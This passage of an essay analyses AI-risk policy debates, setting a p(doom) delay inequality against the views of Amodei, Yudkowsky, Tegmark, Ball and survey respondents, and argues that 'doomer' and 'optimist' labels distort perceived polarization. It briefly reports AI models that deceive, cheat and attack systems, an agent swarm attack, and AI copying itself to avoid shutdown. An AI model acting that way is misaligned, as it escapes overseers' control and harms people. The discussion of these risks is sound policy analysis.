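Delay is better if the second value is larger than the first, which simplifies to

(p − q)(B + L) > c

The risk *p* appears only in the difference *p* − *q*, which is how much risk the delay removes. A high risk is therefore no reason to wait if waiting would barely change it.

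If *B* + *L* = 10 and *c* = 0.2, delay is worth it when it removes more than two percentage points of risk. Someone who thinks waiting would cut the risk from 10 to 5 percent values the delay at 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and favours it. Someone who thinks waiting would cut the risk from 50 to 49 percent values it at 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and opposes it, even though their initial estimate of the risk is five times as high. The second person might believe, for example, that researchers don't know how to make AI safe and still wouldn't know after the delay.

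Credence does matter at the low end, because a delay can't remove more risk than there is. With these numbers, nobody whose *p* is below 2 percent can favour delay, even if waiting would remove all of the risk. A higher *p* isn't enough to justify delay, because the choice also depends on how much of the risk waiting would remove.

How low the probability of doom must be before a measure isn't worth taking depends on the measure's cost. A measure that costs 0.01 instead of 0.2 has to lower the probability by only a tenth of a percentage point to be worthwhile. Mowshowitz argues in *The Three AI Pills* that there is no good case against a long list of cheap measures, including safety testing, auditing and much more research on alignment. He thinks people who take superintelligence fully seriously will also want measures with real downsides, and some of them want an international pause. A person's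 p(doom) should therefore predict their view of a pause better than it predicts their view of safety testing.

The choice between building AI now and never building it is different, because *p* then matters in its own right. If never building has a value of zero, building now is better only when

p < B / (B + L)

With *B* = 4 and *L* = 6, the cutoff is 40 percent. The person at 50 percent who saw no point in delay would then prefer that nobody ever built the technology, so rejecting a delay doesn't have to mean wanting to go ahead.

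Growiec and Prettner work out a much fuller version of this comparison in *The Economics of p(doom)*, using a planner who acts for all of humanity and is realistically risk-averse. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might refuse to build the technology if the risk could not be brought to zero. That refusal can turn into acceptance only if there is no limit to how much better off extra wealth can make people, because *B* can then grow large enough to outweigh extinction. Even then, the planner would pay a lot for safety, because under the inequality each percentage point of risk removed is worth more when success is worth more.

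### What the inequality leaves out

The calculation assumes that if one developer waits, everyone does. Suppose that a delay cuts the risk from 10 to 5 percent if rival companies and countries also wait, but achieves nothing if they carry on, and costs 0.2 either way. If *r* is the chance that they wait, delay is worth it when

r × 0.05 × 10 > 0.2

or when *r* is above 40 percent. Two people with identical views about the technology can therefore disagree about delay because one trusts the Chinese government more. If the most careful developer waits alone and a reckless one takes the lead, the risk could even rise. When American companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. That is discouraging, though a government can denounce a proposal in public and still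 negotiate.

*B*, *L* and *c* are also totals, so they do not show who gains and who loses. The owners of an AI company would collect an unusually large share of *B* and bear much of the cost of a delay, while *L* falls on everybody. A person with an incurable illness might reasonably accept more risk to get AI sooner than a healthy twenty-year-old would. Some people would oppose building it even if the sum were favourable, because they hold that nobody may gamble with the lives of people who have not agreed to it.

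In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but doubts that the industry should be trusted to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A person could accept every number in Amodei's case for a slowdown and still not want him to decide how fast AI development should go.

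Waiting can also be dangerous. A war or an engineered pandemic could occur during the delay, a temporary pause could become permanent, and a government could abuse the powers it takes to enforce the pause. If *q* covers all such disasters, it may be higher than *p*.

Finally, a single p(doom) includes a guess about policy. If Anyone Builds It calls the practice of giving one number defeatist, because it hides the difference between someone who thinks the world can't prevent catastrophe and someone who thinks the world can but won't. Suppose both say 90 percent. The first thinks a determined effort would bring the risk down to 89 percent, and the second thinks it would bring it down to 20 percent. In the example above, the effort is worth 0.1 to the first and 7 to the second. If listeners assume that everyone who gives a high number thinks catastrophe can't be prevented, they may give up when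 they could have prevented it.

People can also misread a low estimate of the risk. A listener may assume that an "optimist" opposes a slowdown, when that person is hopeful because they expect one, like the commenter who thought a treaty was achievable.

### Amodei's estimate and policy

When Jim VandeHei of Axios asked Amodei for his p(doom) in September 2025, Amodei replied "I really hate that term" and then gave a figure of 25 percent (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). He had earlier given a range, usually quoted as 10 to 25 percent. Amodei runs one of the companies furthest ahead in building AI, although a person with such an estimate might be expected to campaign against building it.

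He argues that if Anthropic stopped, others would build powerful AI anyway, perhaps including authoritarian governments. On that view, one company's withdrawal would barely reduce the 25 percent risk and might increase it. Anthropic has tried to show that a careful company can also succeed commercially, so that others copy its safety practices. People who think this strategy is a rationalization can share his estimate but disagree with him about what would happen without Anthropic.

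For about a year after the interview, Amodei did not call for a slowdown. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic and many other safety advocates had been asking for transparency laws, export controls on chips, and data on how AI affects work. He thought these measures were insufficient but the most that had seemed politically possible. According to Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, Amodei in August backed a regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, and denied that he had been too negative about AI.

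Then, on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted the industry to give safety measures time to catch up. His essay is explicit that this does not mean a halt to training or technical progress. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
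- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two require rivals to take part, as you would expect from someone who thinks a single company's delay achieves little. Karpf notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

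Amodei gave no new probability with the new policy, but he did make an argument about *p* − *q*. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can learn from them, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A person could move from "no pause" to "slow down" on that reasoning without changing their p(doom).

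The example is imperfect, though, because his two stated reasons for acting now probably also raised *p*. One was that AI had begun to speed up the development of AI. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

By November, Amodei had moved from making an appeal to proposing legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the five things Amodei wants in any law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI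 from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing in general. Amodei wants these as a minimum, and would leave American states free to go further in most areas.

Mowshowitz supports much of this but thinks it falls well short. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and Mowshowitz objects that he gives no argument for this. They disagree mostly about *q*, the danger that would remain if companies did what Amodei asks. Careful building is a sensible policy if *q* is small, but if it is large, Anthropic is taking part in a race to superintelligence that good practice can't make safe.

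### Yudkowsky, Soares and their critics

Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt. Their p(doom) is far higher than Amodei's, but their case for a halt doesn't depend on that, since they would shut down the field even at 5 percent. Somebody who agrees that a 5 percent risk justifies a shutdown could have a p(doom) a fifth of Amodei's and want a much stricter policy than he does.

Their position is also a form of delay. Researchers at MIRI drafted a treaty in 2025 against the "premature" creation of superintelligence, which would still allow it to be built once people know how to do so safely. In terms of the inequality, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that *p* is close to 100 percent with anything like current methods, and that a halt could last until *q* is much lower. A person who was equally sure of disaster but expected a treaty to collapse within a year would have little reason to support one.

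Several critics of the book think that it greatly overstates the danger but still want governments to act. One reviewer broke the argument for catastrophe into five steps and estimated the chance that each goes wrong, given that the earlier ones have:

- People build superintelligent agents: 90 percent.
- Ordinary training fails to make them safe: 30 percent.
- More sophisticated methods fail too: 30 percent.
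- No near miss frightens people into shutting the systems down: 40 percent.
- The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone: 80 percent.

Multiplying them gives

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

The reviewer called himself a rosy optimist by the standards of people who have studied the subject, but he also called a one-in-forty risk insane and compared it to putting the whole world in a car with a ten-year-old at the wheel. He wants much more alignment research and serious global cooperation, and he worries that readers who become convinced that doom is nearly certain will conclude that everything except a ban is futile.

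At a probability of 2.6 percent, the delay in the example would be justified only if it removed more than three-quarters of the risk. Less burdensome measures would easily be justified. The reviewer can therefore consistently give low odds and still be strongly concerned, though a listener would not expect that combination from either "optimist" or "doomer".

The philosopher William MacAskill, another critic of the book, puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 40 percent. He wants to try many partial remedies at once, including ways to slow an explosive improvement in AI. His range is so wide that a label based on credence hardly fits him, but his policy is fairly definite. He thinks many of these remedies are easy wins, and people need not settle on a probability before adopting those.

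### Tegmark and Ball

Liron Shapira thinks differences in p(doom) explain much of the disagreement over policy, and his best example is a debate he hosted in November 2025 between Max Tegmark and Dean Ball. Tegmark, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had just called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed the ban.

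Shapira asked Dean Ball and Max Tegmark for their p(doom). Ball put the chance that AI takes control of the world and kills large numbers of people at "0.01% or something like that". Tegmark thought it more than 90 percent likely that humanity loses control if companies can still release superintelligence without prior safety approval. In his recap in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Shapira rounded Ball's figure up to about 0.1 percent and called the two men's policies "totally downstream" of their numbers. He predicted that they would have proposed very similar policies if both had put the probability at 25 or 40 percent.

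The arithmetic partly supports him. At Ball's estimate of 0.01 percent, a delay that removed all the risk would gain only 0.001 in the example and give up 0.2. Ball would have a reason to wait only if the stakes, *B* + *L*, were above 2,000 instead of 10. Tegmark's estimate also matters to his argument. He is content for society to learn from its mistakes with most AI, as it did with cars, but makes an exception for superintelligence because he thinks one mistake would be final. The gap between their estimates is large enough to explain the disagreement by itself.

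Ball also expected a law against superintelligence to ban harmless and useful systems, such as one that solves the outstanding problems of mathematics. He thought groups whose jobs or profits were threatened would use a licensing authority to block good products. He expected a ban with exceptions for approved research to create a monopoly, perhaps a global one, which he considered dangerous in itself. His own worst fear was a tyranny in which a small group controlled the technology and most people had little power, and he thought licensing would make that substantially more likely.

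None of these objections depends on a p(doom) of 0.01 percent. Suppose Ball came to believe that the risk of takeover was 25 percent, and that licensing would reduce it to 15 percent but add a 10 percent risk of an equally bad tyranny. The total risk would be unchanged, and he would still oppose licensing. Shapira might answer that nobody who took a 25 percent risk seriously would worry so much about regulators, and he may be right about most people. The debate can't show whether he is right about Ball, who did not believe the risk was that high.

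Tegmark's figure of "more than 90 percent" is also less gloomy than it sounds. It applied only if there was no regulation, and he said he was quite optimistic because he did not think China would allow a race to build something nobody could control. He was describing a choice between two futures, so the figure was an argument for regulation rather than a forecast.

Tegmark and Ball were also closer on policy than might be expected from their probability estimates, which differed by a factor of about 9,000. Tegmark said he would be very happy to begin with one light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the government. Ball was open to guarantees about how companies test their models, depending on the details.

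Other supporters of Tegmark's ban had different reasons. By his account, the former military chief Mike Mullen saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders objected on grounds of human dignity. Some of these people would presumably want the ban even if they were sure nobody would die.

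Shapira's claim is convincing if it is narrowed to people with a very low p(doom), who will seldom support burdensome precautions against extinction. Shapira has said that arguing over 30 versus 70 percent would be a waste of time if everyone were between 10 and 90. Within that range, the number alone doesn't determine which policies a person supports.

### Separate names for whether and when to build

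One response is to use different words for the two questions. In 2024 Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, suggested names for ranges of p(doom) and separate terms for views on whether and when to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. One of these policy terms is "AGI eventualist", which, as the name suggests, means someone who thinks humanity should build AGI at some point, whether soon or much later. Another, "AGI variabilist", is less clear, but seems to mean someone whose answer varies with the circumstances.

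With separate terms for probability and policy, a speaker can describe combinations that "optimist" and "doomer" obscure. Tegmark said in the debate that building superintelligence safely in 20 years would be much better than rushing to build it in three. That makes him something of an eventualist, and he also puts the risk of going ahead unprepared very high. Someone with a p(doom) of 2 percent could also be an eventualist, or could want AGI never to exist because it would put people out of work.

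Few people use these terms, so a newcomer would need them explained. They also don't cover how to slow development or who should enforce it, which account for most of the practical disagreements among Amodei, Tegmark and Ball. The description "wants a treaty before anyone builds superintelligence" is longer than "eventualist", but readers can understand it without a definition.

### Survey evidence

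A survey could show how people's probability estimates relate to the policies they support by asking the same people about both and comparing each person's answers. The available surveys mostly don't do this. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks deserved higher priority. We would expect this pattern if people with different estimates can agree more easily on measures that require little sacrifice than on those that require a lot, but the totals don't show which respondents held which view.

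Tegmark cited a poll in which 95 percent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. In YouGov's October 2025 survey, 53 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Together, these results imply that at least 42 percent oppose a race without thinking destruction even somewhat likely. That figure is rough, because the polls used different samples and the word "race" invites opposition, but it suggests that many people want caution for reasons other than a high p(doom).

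A small online poll aimed at effective altruists came closer to the right design by asking for both people's p(doom) and the lowest p(doom) at which developing AGI would be unacceptable. The median estimate was 15 percent and the median limit was 1 percent, so the typical respondent thought the risk was about fifteen times the acceptable level. But only five to seven people answered the question about the limit, too few to support any general conclusion.

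One respondent gave a 15 percent chance that AGI would lead to mass loss of life and a 60 percent chance that it would take power from humanity without such loss, yet he set his limit at 80 percent. He thought that even an AI that had taken control would probably help to end poverty and disease, and he feared that a pause might become permanent. Still, he wanted developers to pause after reaching AGI, before going on to superintelligence.

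## How the labels affect perceived polarization and consensus

Someone who knows only people's labels can misjudge how divided the debate is. People with opposite labels may nearly agree, in which case the labels can make *perceived polarization* (how far apart people believe two sides are) greater than the actual difference. The labels can also create *false consensus*, in which people appear to agree because they share a label but in fact disagree about a great deal.

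### Two camps on one scale

If a newspaper calls everyone with a p(doom) of 10 percent or more a doomer and everyone else an optimist, two people with the same label can be almost ten times as far apart as two people with opposite labels. A doomer at 99 percent is 89 percentage points away from a doomer at 10 percent, who is only 9 points away from an optimist at 1 percent.

One objection is that percentage points are a poor measure of distance for small probabilities. Going from 1 to 10 percent makes a catastrophe ten times as likely, while going from 50 to 59 percent makes it only about 1.2 times as likely. By ratio, the gap between 1 and 10 percent is almost the same as the gap between 10 and 99 percent. But ratios understate differences at the top of the scale. Going from 50 to 99 percent slightly less than doubles the probability of a catastrophe, yet it cuts the chance of avoiding one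 from 50 to 1 percent.

*Log-odds* treat both ends of the scale alike. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 10 percent means odds of 10/90, or 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The formula gives about −4.6 for 1 percent, −2.2 for 10 percent and +4.6 for 99 percent. The two doomers, at 10 and 99 percent, are therefore 6.8 apart, while the doomer at 10 percent and the optimist at 1 percent are only 2.4 apart.

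Distance in log-odds also measures how much evidence it would take to move one person to the other's view. Evidence that is twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't should double a person's odds of catastrophe, whatever they believed before. An optimist at 1 percent would need between three and four such pieces of evidence to reach 10 percent, while someone at 10 percent would need almost ten to reach 99 percent.

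| Two people | Labels | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | Different | 9 | 2.4 |
| 10% and 99% | Same | 89 | 6.8 |
| 9% and 11% | Different | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.01% and 10% | Different | 10 | 7.0 |
| 0.01% and 9% | Same | 9 | 6.9 |

The comparison depends on which optimist the newspaper picks. Yann LeCun put the risk below 0.01 percent, and in log-odds even 0.01 percent is slightly further from 10 percent than 99 percent is. The optimists also disagree among themselves about as much as the doomers do, although their differences look smaller in percentage points.

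A cutoff can exaggerate changes of opinion too. If 30 people in a group of 100 move from 9 to 11 percent, the group has 30 new doomers, but its average estimate has risen by only 0.6 percentage points.

### Perceived polarization between political parties

Putting things into groups tends to make the groups look further apart. In a 1963 experiment, Henri Tajfel and Alan Wilkes asked people to judge the lengths of eight lines. When the four shorter lines were labeled A and the four longer ones B, people exaggerated the difference between the two sets.

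Something similar happens with American political parties. Westfall, Van Boven and colleagues (2015), in *Perceiving Political Polarization in the United States*, analysed more than 20,000 responses to a national election survey that ran for decades. Respondents placed themselves on seven-point scales for issues such as government spending, then placed the Democratic and Republican parties on the same scales. They typically saw a gap between the parties about twice as wide as the gap between ordinary Democrats' and Republicans' own answers. Independents saw the parties as closer together than supporters of either party did. People who identified strongly with a party, or who held extreme views, saw a wider gap.

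A factor of two may overstate the error. People asked to place "the Republican Party" may think of its politicians, who can be more extreme than its voters, but the researchers compared their guesses with voters' answers. A survey of 2,444 Californians avoided this problem. Half gave their own views on two issues, and the other half guessed the answers of "Californians who call themselves liberal" and "Californians who call themselves conservative". Those who guessed still tended to overestimate the gap between the two groups. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette, Matthew Levendusky and Neil Malhotra found the same mistake when they asked about "typical" Democrats and Republicans.

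These surveys can't show that labels cause the mistake, because everyone who guessed had a label to base the guess on. Election maps allow a better test. In *Seeing Red (and Blue)*, Rutchick, Smyth and Konrath showed people state-by-state results of a presidential election. Some saw each state in the winner's solid red or blue, and others saw shades of purple that matched the share of the vote. Those who saw the two-colour maps thought the nation was more divided and stereotyped the states' residents more. A two-colour map gives a narrowly won state the same colour as an easily won one, much as "doomer" and "optimist" each give the same label to people with mild and strong views.

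The Schloss Lab's *Red and blue states* describes a later experiment in which people estimated how eight swing states would vote. A continuous colour scale reduced the exaggeration, and so did switching from red and blue to orange and green. The new colours may have helped because they were unfamiliar, or because nobody had labelled them "Democrat" and "Republican". If the labels were responsible, part of the exaggeration comes from what people already associate with the parties.

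Those associations can be far off. Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood found that Americans think 32 percent of Democratic supporters are gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender, but the true figure is 6 percent. Americans also think 38 percent of Republican supporters earn over $250,000 a year, but only 2 percent do, according to The Monkey Cage's *Polarization in your head* (2016). Druckman, Klar and colleagues argue in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization* that the party names make people think of politically active ideologues instead of typical voters.

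More recent work suggests that people's main mistake is underestimating how much opinions vary within each party. Dias, Lelkes and Pearl (2024), in *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans’ policy attitudes*, ran five studies with 9,405 American adults. Participants placed 20 tokens on an 11-point scale to show where 20 Democrats stood on abortion, border control or gun control, and did the same for Republicans. In the sample that matched the American population, people underestimated the spread of opinion within each party, even their own, by more than half. They did not consistently overestimate how extreme the average Democrat or Republican was.

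In another of their experiments, some participants gave a single position for each party instead of placing tokens. They put the parties 5.7 to 6.4 points apart, while those who placed tokens put them 4.8 to 5.2 points apart. The true gap was 3.0 to 3.7 points, so both groups overestimated it in that sample. Participants tended to place their extreme tokens before their moderate ones, which suggests that extreme examples come to mind first. A person who has to sum up a party in one number may stop at those.

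If the same thing happens with AI, a reader who sees the word "doomer" will think of Eliezer Yudkowsky and assume that other doomers are much like him. The reader would then miss how much doomers differ from one another, which dividing the debate into two camps also hides.

### From parties to AI

All of this evidence comes from American politics, so applying it to "doomer" and "optimist" is an extrapolation. Westfall and colleagues describe the closest precedent, a study from the Vietnam War. University of Oregon students who called themselves "hawks" or "doves" estimated the views of both groups and overestimated how far apart they were. Like "doomer", these were nicknames for people who held an opinion, and did not depend on joining or voting for anything.

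We can't tell from party politics whether the effect is stronger or weaker for AI. It could be stronger because most Americans know some Democrats and Republicans, but few have met anyone they would call a doomer. It could be weaker because many people in the AI debate publish numerical estimates of the risk, which readers can look up.

News coverage that stresses division may also widen the perceived gap. A conflict between Anthropic staff and the White House makes a better story than two people who both want audits. *Illusory interparty disagreement* reports that Democrats and Republicans largely agree on which hate speech to censor first but don't know it, and suggests that stories from interest groups and the media may contribute to the misunderstanding. The researchers observed the misunderstanding but only proposed this explanation for it, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments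 with maps.

### Field's two clusters of beliefs

People would be right to perceive polarization if opinion about AI fell into two camps. Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, seems at first to show two camps. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers.

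Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical concepts, four of them from AI safety. They marked their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and chose when humanity should build AGI, from "never" to "as fast as possible". Field found that the answers formed two clusters:

- *AI as a controllable tool*: future AIs will have no goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and talk of catastrophe is generally overstated.
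- *AI as an uncontrollable agent*: advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

People who leaned towards the "tool" beliefs also tended to want AGI sooner. The table shows the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement and the average answer in each profession, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

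| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
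| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field's clusters are groups of beliefs, not groups of people. Beliefs about AI can go together while the people who hold them are spread along a continuous range. Similarly, tall people tend to have long arms and big feet, but people don't fall into two separate sizes.

The links between the beliefs are also fairly weak. Field connected two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that level, one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Many respondents must have mixed the two outlooks, since 43 percent called catastrophic risks overstated and 77 percent thought researchers should be concerned about them. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least 20 percent agreed with both statements.

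Responses also did not cluster at opposite ends of the scale. If half the respondents had answered 1 and half had answered 5, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, would have been 2. For the five statements in the table it was between 1.0 and 1.3, less than if responses had been spread evenly over all five answers. Two moderate camps could still produce these figures, but not two extreme ones. Academics and people in industry were mostly close to neutral on average, so the sharpest contrast is between worried safety researchers and a near-neutral majority. That contrast is shaky because the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

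Respondents' familiarity with safety research was low. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and their own survival. Only 21 percent of respondents knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Those who knew more about safety research tended to be more worried. Among respondents who knew about *scalable oversight*, meaning methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15 percent thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

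Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement, but worried people also have more reason to read about safety. Field's survey included a small test in which each respondent read one of four randomly assigned short texts and then responded to the same statements again. Three of the texts were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and Field could not show that any text had an effect. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result does not support the view that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments.

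### A disagreement that survived discussion

A much longer attempt at persuasion also left people far apart. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament had not materially moved either side. The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group: 11 people concerned about AI, all of them specialists, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how they read, debated and made forecasts over eight weeks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

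They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered only extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

| | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% | 24.9 | 5.8 |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 5.3 |

The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only about 8 percent in log-odds. Some of this narrowing was unrelated to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

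Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that the answer would, on average, close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two sides. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 looks like such a demonstration, so their estimates from 2023 may be out of date.

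In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics started from the assumption that the world would keep changing slowly, as it usually has. The concerned participants started from a different precedent, pointing out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. One reader of the report suggested that the concerned side has to rely on long arguments because it is predicting a break with history. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

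The disagreement was much smaller when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms: extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being. The concerned group's median estimate was 40 percent and the sceptics' was 30 percent, a difference of 0.4 in log-odds. Both groups also thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. "Doomer" and "optimist" therefore describe these people badly, because much of their disagreement was about how soon AI would become dangerous and whether it would then kill everyone.

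Some of the sceptics did not accept their label either. One felt concerned about the risk and was in the sceptical camp only because of a lower estimate. Another thought a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance, since both were "too damn high".

This study is good evidence that a large disagreement can persist through patient discussion, so better labels would not remove it. The study is not evidence that most people belong to one of two camps, because the researchers chose participants who disagreed strongly and left out anyone with an estimate in between, such as 3 or 5 percent.

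### Agreement between opposed forecasts

Other people with opposed views have written down what they agree on. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon transforms the world. The same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Their newsletter of the same name has discussed why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

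But at a workshop in July 2025, people from both sides tried to identify strong disagreements about the next few years and failed. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agree on 11 points, among them:

- Nobody has solved alignment, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
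- Current AI systems should not control nuclear weapons, data centres or other critical systems on their own.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures, let independent auditors test their models and protect whistleblowers.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.
- The spread of AI products through the economy is generally good.

The *AI 2027* team endorses the spread of AI, and the other side calls alignment unsolved. A reader who thought of the team as "doomers" might not expect either position. Both sides also agree that the world would not be normal at all if *strong AGI*, AI that can do virtually everything people can, arrived within a decade.

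Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with *AI 2027* about whether AI will soon surpass people. Three of its authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep outperforming the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Narayanan and Kapoor also think other means of control will help if alignment fails, but *AI 2027* expects those to stop working as AI becomes superhuman.

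The statement shows that six people with opposed forecasts could agree on a fair amount of policy when they wanted to find agreement. It doesn't show that their shared views are correct. They all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. An OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026, so both sides underestimated AI, at least in mathematics.

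In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement on broader aims. They argue that humanity needs a way to live with AI that leaves people meaningful control over their lives, and enough international stability to achieve this. Most people on either side could probably accept these aims, partly because the aims leave the hardest choices open.

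### Sorting people into camps

Labels might also change what people believe, not only what others believe about them. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) warn of *ideological sorting*, in which people with many different combinations of views end up in a few exclusive groups. They discuss the AI safety community and critics focused on present harms, but the argument also applies to doomers and optimists.

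Suppose half of a group of 100 people worry about extinction, and half worry about the harm AI already does. If the two worries are unrelated, about 25 people have both, 25 have neither, and 50 have only one. If the group then sorts itself completely, 50 people worry only about extinction and 50 only about present harms. The total for each worry hasn't changed, but nobody is left who has both and can explain each side to the other. Bristow and colleagues value such people as "surprising validators", who can point out when the other side is right. They fear that people who believe there are two hostile camps will start to behave accordingly and make the belief come true.

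They argue that the conflict is less severe than the media suggest, and list many questions that cut across it, such as whether companies should publish their models for anyone to use and whether AI firms have too much power. They also admit a fundamental disagreement, since one camp thinks uncontrollable AI is a real prospect and the other considers it negligible. But they did not measure how strongly people's answers to these questions correlate, so their case that the conflict is overstated rests on examples.

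Adding a third camp does not necessarily help. *The Economics of p(doom)* contrasts "techno-optimists", who expect an explosion of wealth, with "AI doomers", and describes a middle camp that thinks both the hopes and the fears are hugely exaggerated. But the techno-optimists and the doomers both expect AI to become very powerful, while the middle camp does not. Someone like Dario Amodei, who expects great benefits and sees a 25 percent chance of things going very badly, belongs with both extremes.

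Views on AI risk show signs of dividing along party lines. Bristow and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the dispute had not become fully partisan. YouGov's polls have since shown liberals growing more worried than conservatives, but they don't show whether the labels contributed. President Trump's attacks on the warnings and the general hostility between the parties are at least as likely to be responsible.

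### How labels create false consensus

The Center for AI Safety kept its May 2023 Statement on AI Risk to one sentence because, as the AI researcher David Krueger had suggested, more people would agree to a sentence than to a long letter.

This drew signatures from more than 100 professors of AI, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. But the signatories disagree about how large the risk is and what to do about it. Scott Aaronson, who put the risk at about 2 percent, favoured going ahead with extreme caution. Amodei kept building some of the world's most powerful AI. Max Tegmark, who put the risk at more than 90 percent without regulation, later called for a ban on superintelligence.

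A more specific text can provoke strong objections, as a longer letter had two months earlier. In it, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but researchers who work on AI's present harms objected that the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks.

The one-sentence statement is good evidence that serious people, including some who profit from AI, consider extinction a real possibility. It is not evidence that hundreds of experts expect extinction or want AI development to stop. It also doesn't show what share of experts agree, because there is no count of those who read it and declined to sign.

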